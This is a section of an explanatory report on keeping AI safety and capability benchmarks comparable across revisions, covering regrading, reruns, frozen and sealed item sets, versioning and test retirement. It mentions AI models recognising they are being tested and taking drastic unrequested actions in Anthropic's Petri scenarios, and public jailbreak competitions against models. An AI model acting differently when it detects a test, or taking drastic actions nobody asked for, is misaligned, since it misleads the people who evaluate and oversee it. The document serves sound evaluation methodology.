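### Regrading, rerunning and rewriting

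A recent correction to HEPToolBench required only regrading. The benchmark tests whether models can operate particle physics software, either by writing its commands directly or by filling in a structured form that a program converts into commands. Singh and Vempati (2026) explain in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* that two of the graders for directly written commands had penalised models for breaking conventions that the prompts never mentioned. They corrected both graders in version 1.2.1 and regraded the saved answers of all 42 model deployments. The new scores are therefore comparable with each other, and because the answers are the same, comparing the old and new scores shows the effect of the correction.

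One unfairness remains in version 1.2.1, where the graders reject directly written commands wrapped in formatting marks but remove the same marks from structured answers. On the full set, models passed 21 of 210 tasks with commands and 159 of 210 with structured answers. Singh and Vempati checked how much this unequal treatment mattered for 17 of the deployments. When formatting marks counted against both formats, models passed 2 of 85 tasks with commands and 20 with structured answers. When the marks counted against neither, models passed 11 with commands and 72 with structured answers. Structured answers did better under both rules, but the size of their advantage depends on the rule, and nobody has yet regraded all 42 deployments under a single rule.

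When a test gains new tasks, models have to be rerun on it. In early 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1. PulseAugur's *METR updates AI time horizon estimates with new tasks and infrastructure* reports that the number of tasks grew by 34%. METR also switched its testing software from Vivaria to the UK institute's Inspect. When it reran models, most new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, so the two versions give broadly similar results for individual models.

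The two versions agree less well on the trend. The estimated pace of progress since 2023 rose by about 20% in version 1.1, to a doubling roughly every 131 days. Someone who compared the old pace from version 1.0 with the new pace from version 1.1 would see an acceleration that came from the revision. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1 (Current)* makes this mistake easier to avoid by listing the two versions as separate series and providing the data and analysis code for both.

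The later correction to METR's curve fitting shows why a tester should recalculate old results instead of adjusting them by a fixed percentage. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. Cutting every model's time horizon by 20% would have understated those of the earlier models.

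Anthropic's conversation simulator, Petri, changed more fundamentally. *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes 70 new scenarios, rewritten versions of the old ones, and a classifier that makes the simulated user act more realistically, all intended to stop models from recognising the test. Anthropic ran ten models with and without the rewriting and the classifier. On Claude models, the two together reduced stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47%.

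Rates of misbehaviour stayed mostly the same, but several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. This is probably because the rewritten scenarios hide the temptation so well that some models miss it. A reader who compared scores from before and after the update could mistake the drop for better behaviour.

Anthropic's comparison works as a bridge run for the rewriting and the classifier, but it left out the 70 new scenarios, so old and new Petri scores are not directly comparable. Anthropic instead ran a set of recent models on all 181 scenarios, so readers can compare those models with each other. It warns that the scores mean little in absolute terms, because they depend on how many scenarios happen to give models an opportunity for each kind of misbehaviour. A fixed pass mark on Petri would therefore set a different standard whenever someone added scenarios.

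### A frozen core, a renewed set and a sealed set

After the reading anomaly, NAEP separated its trend test from its main test. The trend test kept the same questions and procedures, while the main test followed changes in teaching. A safety tester could do the same and also keep a third set of items sealed until a major decision.

| Part | What it is for | When it changes | Use in a release decision |
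|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen core | Comparing models over the years | Only by starting a new series | A fail is a warning; a pass is not enough |
| Renewed set | Finding present forms of misuse | Every few months, with bridge runs | The model must pass |
| Sealed set | Confirming the result on unseen items | Each block serves for one decision | The model must pass |

NAEP's experience supports the first two parts, with some reservations. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, notes that the trends from the two tests don't quite match where they overlap. This is expected because their content differs, but it means a safety tester has to decide beforehand what each result will be used for.

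A question can start to measure something different even if nobody changes it. Kolen cites a NAEP science question about acid rain that became easier over the years, presumably because acid rain was in the news so much. A harmful request can change in the same way if its subject becomes notorious and developers train their models to refuse it.

NAEP removes trend questions whose difficulty has changed sharply, but this can also hide real change. If models become much better at refusing requests about stalking, the questions containing those requests will look faulty, and dropping them would erase the improvement from the results. A tester should look for a separate reason to remove such questions, such as a leak, before dropping them.

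The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, is close to a renewed set. It covers 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, with private items, dated results and a list of changes. Many of its attacks come from public competitions, where people win prizes for breaking anonymous models. Gray Swan has held 19 of these since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations. Such competitions are a good way to find attacks that the tester hadn't thought of.

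Attack competitions are a poor way to measure a trend. In the November 2026 competition, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts on the strongest model and 11.4% on the weakest. If next year's figures are lower, the models may be safer, or the attackers may be less skilled or less interested in the prizes. To measure the trend, the tester would have to freeze a sample of this year's successful attacks and run it on next year's models. Even that would favour the new models if developers had trained them to resist those attacks.

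The sealed set gives the best protection against leaks and tuning, but it runs out. Suppose the tester writes 4,000 requests and splits them at random into four blocks of 1,000. The blocks are equally hard apart from sampling error, so the tester can use each for one decision without a bridge run. A developer that releases a major model every three months will use up all four in a year. If a model fails and the developer tries again, the tester must use another block or apply the stricter limits for repeated attempts on the same one.

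Used blocks can move to the renewed set, where the safety team can read them. NAEP had a similar supply problem in its early years, when it published a third to a half of its questions after some tests and kept the rest for later comparison. According to Haertel, the shrinking stock of secret questions was one of the main reasons for NAEP's redesign.

A sealed set also ages and may contain undiscovered faults. Independent reviewers should check each block before the tester seals it, and the tester should replace any block that has been sealed too long. The limit could be a few months for a fast-moving subject such as hacking, or years for plain requests about nerve agents.

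### Approving changes and retiring a test

Inspect Evals, the UK institute's public library of more than 200 evaluations, gives every test a version such as 3-A. Its *Task Versioning* requires the number to rise whenever results may no longer be comparable with earlier ones, and the letter to advance when the way of running the test changes. Someone who finds scores labelled 2-C and 3-C therefore knows not to compare them without further evidence.

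The library has a separate version number from the test, which could confuse readers. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* classes corrections to graders and data loading as patches, the smallest kind of library update. But a corrected grader can change a score by many points, so testers should publish the test's version as well as the library's. Neither version number shows how much a change affects scores, so measuring that requires a bridge run or a regrade.

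Since a November 2026 release, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* (2026) has accepted code changes only from approved contributors. This limits who can propose a change, but someone outside the model's team must still judge, before seeing the new scores, whether the change affects comparability. Hu and colleagues had a second expert check every correction to SciCode, which is a good standard for changes to answers or grading.

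Zwick and colleagues advised NAEP to use new questions for long-range trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive tests. An AI tester could likewise include new requests in two rounds without counting them, and use the results to find faults in the requests and estimate their difficulty. If a new form of attack needs urgent testing, the tester can add it to the renewed set immediately and leave it out of the trend until later.

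A tester should also write down in advance what would cause it to retire a test. The exact limits are a matter of judgement, but reasonable ones for the harmful-request test might be:

- the best five models are too close to the ceiling to tell apart in two rounds running;
- later models do more than 2 points better on the published half than on the secret half;
- an audit finds faults in more than 5% of the items;
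- reviewers agree that the items no longer resemble present misuse, and can't write comparable replacements.

NAEP's board retired the science trend by leaving science out of the 2004 round, because the content was seriously out of date and nobody was sure how to replace it. NAEP kept the reading and mathematics trends through an update that year by collecting data under the old and new procedures side by side. The results differed by only a few points.

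Running two versions of a chat test side by side costs little. Ten models answering two lists of 1,000 requests produce 20,000 answers, and grading them would cost about $80 at the rate Sunkavalli paid for essay marking, roughly $4 per thousand. Agent tests cost far more. At the UK institute's average of about $10 per attempt on hacking tasks, running ten models once through two sets of 100 tasks would cost about $20,000. Expert time may cost even more, because many of SciCode's faults were visible only to someone who redid the physics.

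These costs put the frozen core at risk, because a trend test rarely seems urgent in any one year. NAEP postponed its 2016 trend tests to 2020 and then to 2024, mainly to save money. If a safety tester skips the core for a few years, the older models may no longer be available for a bridge run. The tester should therefore set aside money for the core before paying for new tests.
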